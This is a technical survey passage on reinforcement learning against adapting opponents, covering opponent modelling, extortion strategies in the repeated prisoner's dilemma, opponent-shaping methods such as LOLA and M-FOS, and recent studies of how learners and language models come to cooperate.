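Most of the methods so far rely on the opponent keeping one policy throughout an episode and on the population staying the same between episodes. Opponents that learn break both assumptions because their policies change, so older observations may no longer describe their behaviour.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, one opponent plays rock 60% of the time and another 30%. If the first opponent switches to the second's habits after 100 rounds, a learner that still assumes a fixed identity needs on average about another 100 rounds before its posterior returns to even odds. The learner can give old observations less weight, but then it will be less sure about opponents that never change.

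The learner's play also affects how the opponent changes. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma gives a learning partner a reason to defect too. A policy that is a best response to the current mixture can therefore lead to a worse mixture later.

One remedy is to treat a long series of games as a single episode, so that an opponent with a fixed learning rule counts as one fixed policy again. But if both players train this way, each faces a learning rule that changes as the other trains.

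### Predicting how the opponent will improve

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, try to keep up with a learning opponent by imagining its next improvements. Their system, MBOM, first plays against varied opponents. From these games it learns a policy, a model of the game's dynamics and a basic model of the opponent, called level 0. During a match it repeats four steps:

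1. Update the level-0 model with the opponent's latest actions.
2. Simulate the game to find the opponent's best replies to the learner's current policy, and train a copy of the opponent model on them. This gives level 1.
3. Let the learner respond to level 1, find the opponent's best replies to that, and so on for higher levels.
4. Weight the levels by how well each predicts the opponent's real actions, and respond to the weighted average.

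The weights follow Bayes' rule, but a decaying average makes recent actions count more.

One test was a football game in which the learner was a goalkeeper facing a single shooter. The shooter either kept a fixed policy, kept learning during play, or learned while predicting the goalkeeper's actions. The table gives the goalkeeper's win rate over five training runs. PPO has no opponent model, and Meta-MAPG trains for opponents that learn.

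| Method | Fixed shooter | Learning shooter | Learning and predicting shooter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |

With only the level-0 model, MBOM did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against those that learned or predicted. The higher levels therefore seem to help MBOM anticipate changes in the opponent. The theoretical support is weaker, because Yu and colleagues' proof that the weights converge assumes the opponent uses the imagined levels with fixed probabilities, which excludes an opponent that keeps improving.

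MBOM predicts how the opponent's policy will change, but it doesn't plan its own actions to influence that change. This limitation matters less in zero-sum games, which made up most of the tests, than in games where both players could gain from cooperating.

### Extortion

A player can exploit an opponent's ability to adapt. For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Cooperating then lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

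Suppose one player, the extortioner, cooperates with probability 0.8 if the other player has just cooperated, and never after a defection. Each time the other player cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains 1.6 on average in the next round. Its best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, and a player that simply follows its own reward will do so, even though it earns 0.6 points per round while the extortioner earns 1.2. The other player can avoid this unequal split only by always defecting, which leaves both with nothing in the long run.

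This is one of the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012. They guarantee that the extortioner's long-run gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other player's, in this case double.

Two extortioners score poorly against each other. The next table gives their expected total payoffs over 100 rounds when both cooperate in the first round and neither cooperates after a defection.

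| First player returns cooperation | Second player returns cooperation | First player's total | Second player's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of the time | 80% of the time | 5 | 5 |
| Always | 80% of the time | 8 | 11 |
| Always | Always | 100 | 100 |

The first player gains by becoming more cooperative even though the second still extorts it, and the second then gains by doing the same. They end up playing tit for tat. But a player gains by becoming more cooperative only if the other returns cooperation more than half the time. Two players who always defect have no reason to change, so selfish learners can get stuck defecting.

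### Methods that take the opponent's learning into account

An ordinary learner with network weights θ improves its return J(θ, φ) as if the opponent's weights φ were constant. Researchers in this area call it a naive learner. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead improves

J(θ, φ + α ∇_φ J_opp(θ, φ)),

where J_opp is the opponent's return and α is the size of its learning step. The added term is the opponent's expected next update. It depends on θ, so LOLA can favour behaviour that makes the opponent learn to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit for tat.

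LOLA needs the opponent's weights, payoffs and learning rule, or estimates of them. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when both players use LOLA. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long episode and learns by trial and error how to influence it, without modelling the opponent's update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that M-FOS rediscovered extortion, although nobody had built it in.

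In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why such methods sometimes lead to cooperation. They first studied policies that remember one round, whose returns they could calculate exactly. Agents that took their opponent's learning into account learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they became cooperative.

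Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. The presence of naive learners gives learning-aware agents an incentive to switch from defection to extortion, and they then have an incentive to become fairer when they face other extortioners.

LOLA combines both pressures if it looks only a few updates ahead, because its simulated opponent is still close to the real one. When Meulemans and colleagues made it look 20 updates ahead, it learned only to extort, and two such agents did badly when paired.

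### Replacing naive learners with fixed policies

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that none of this machinery is necessary. Their learners play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the extortion example. They face another learner in half their games and a fixed policy in the other half. Each fixed policy is defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners are recurrent networks whose input includes the whole history of the game but not the kind of opponent they face.

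The learners came to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead:

- telling the learners who their opponent was, by giving them a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a marker for another learner;
- removing the fixed policies, so that learners met only each other.

The harm from revealing the identity is consistent with the earlier result that free information about the opponent can't lower the best achievable return. That result assumed that informing the learner doesn't change its opponents, and here it does. With the label, a network can develop one policy for fixed opponents and another for other learners. What it learns from the fixed opponents then need not affect its games with learners, which become ordinary training between two selfish players.

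### The two learning algorithms and the role of pretraining

Weis and colleagues obtained these results with two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduce, trains a network to predict everything in the game, including the learner's own actions. The player simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network to estimate the value Q(h, a) of each action, then acts with probabilities

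π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(β Q(h, a)),

where p(a | h) is the network's prediction of its own action and β is 0.01. An action worth 10 points more than another therefore gains only about 10% in relative odds. The network then trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

Both algorithms use recurrent networks of the same size and learn only from the player's own observations, actions and rewards, without access to the opponent's weights or learning rule. They differ in what they learn before playing against other learners. PPI first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed policies. These games stay in its training data and still make up about a quarter of it in the last cycle.

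When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies from PPI's training, they also replaced the 200,000 pretraining games with sequences of random actions, so either change could have caused the defection. A2C has no such pretraining, so its results don't have this problem. It cooperated when the population included the fixed policies and defected when it didn't.

A2C cooperated even though it doesn't predict its own actions, which helps to rule out another explanation, that the cooperation depends on self-prediction. That explanation comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the theory PPI builds on, in which agents that predict their own actions can reason about others running similar algorithms, and may cooperate for that reason.

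### From varied opponents to cooperation

Weis and colleagues propose that playing against varied opponents teaches a learner to adapt during play, that this adaptation makes it vulnerable to extortion, and that mutual extortion ends in cooperation. They tested each of these claims separately.

| Experiment | Result with PPI | Result with A2C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train only against fixed policies | Finds the best response during a game | Same |
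| Freeze that player and train a new one against it | New player extorts it, earning about 0.9 per round | New player earns about 1.25 per round |
| Train two such exploiters against each other | They come to cooperate | They move towards cooperation, but some pairs return to defection |

The results from both algorithms support the first link well. The second is also convincing, since the new player took the larger share of the reward in both cases. However, A2C's exploiter played irregularly, which Weis and colleagues interpret as a complex adversarial strategy, so it may have found a weakness specific to that network.

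The last step is the least certain. Weis and colleagues attribute A2C's relapses to unstable training. Another possibility is that learners lose their ability to adapt unless they keep meeting fixed policies. A2C's cooperation in the full mixed population is consistent with this explanation.

These experiments show that the chain can work, but not that it causes the cooperation in the mixed population. Learners might also cooperate because they mistake each other for fixed policies that reward cooperation. Such policies are fairly common. Cooperating earns a learner more reward than defecting if it makes the opponent at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time. This is true of one in eight random policies that respond only to the learner's last move. Both changes that led to defection would also have prevented this mistake.

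There is some direct evidence of extortion in the mixed population. Partway through training, both kinds of learner tried to extort each other early in a game, and cooperation rose later in the same game. Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has stable points where no small adjustment would improve any network's predictions of the games it helps to produce, but the proof doesn't establish that the players cooperate at these points.

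### Attempts to reproduce and extend the result

No replication of the Weis experiment appears to have been published. The closest later work is *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system, DUOS, learns a rule for updating a policy after each match, using only the player's own experience. It trained against copies of itself, naive learners and simple fixed strategies. By the end of a 50-match series, a naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds against DUOS, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in over 99% of the final rounds.

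This looks like the same pattern, but during training Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of both copies' returns. DUOS was therefore directly rewarded for cooperating with itself, so the result is not evidence that selfish learners would cooperate with copies of themselves.

Lee and colleagues also rebuilt several earlier methods, with mixed success. Their version of the neural-network method by Meulemans and colleagues learned to exploit naive learners, but it did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups. It scored 0.035 on a test for which Lee and colleagues had set a pass mark of 0.5. No code for the original was available, so the reconstruction may be at fault. The finding still weakens the earlier evidence that mixed groups of neural networks learn to cooperate, but it doesn't affect the exact calculations for simple policies.

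In their tournament, exploiters also did poorly against each other when they met without further training. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points per round and mutual defection 1. M-FOS and the related method SHAPER, both trained only against naive learners, earned 3.88 and 3.53 against a naive learner but only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. Extortioners evidently need to train together before they cooperate, as they did in the Weis experiments.

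### Beyond one small game

Varied opponents are unusually easy to generate in the prisoner's dilemma. Five numbers describe a fixed policy, and many random choices of those numbers produce opponents worth adapting to. Random policies are much less useful in a game like Overcooked, where a trainer would have to use one of the methods described earlier for generating partners.

Strategies for this game also transfer poorly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, point out that a change in the noise, the payoffs, the number of actions or the order of moves can require a different strategy. The known length of the game is also a concern, because defecting in the last round always gives a higher payoff, and a more capable learner might reason backwards from there and defect in earlier rounds too. Weis and colleagues consider 100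 rounds long enough to avoid this with their small networks.

Methods that model or influence the opponent's learning have worked in a wider range of games. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also learned to cooperate in a two-player game where someone has to clean a river for apples to grow. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied one such method, Advantage Alignment, to language models. The method favours actions that benefit the opponent when the learner has recently been doing well, and actions that hurt the opponent when the learner has been doing badly. The resulting models cooperated in three games and resisted exploitation. But training requires estimates of how good each action was for the opponent, which Weis and colleagues' approach doesn't need.

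Weis and colleagues expect their result to extend to large pretrained models, which already adapt to their input and have been trained on many kinds of behaviour. Pretraining alone is evidently not enough to maintain cooperation, since Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several initially cooperative language models greedy in all three games. Each model trained against other copies or earlier versions of itself, so the setup resembles the Weis experiment without fixed policies. Adding a varied set of fixed opponents to that training would directly test whether the Weis result extends to such models.

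It is also unclear whether language models can be extorted in the way the theory requires. In *SODE* (2026), language models played against extortionate opponents, and the outcomes clustered near mutual defection, with low payoffs for both sides. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, kept cooperating with generous opponents but soon stopped cooperating with extortionate ones. Gemma, however, cooperated about equally often with both, and Llama tended to cooperate more with the extortionate ones. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), an opponent did steer language models towards outcomes in its own favour, but those models were updating their weights between games, whereas the Weis account depends on players giving in during a single game.
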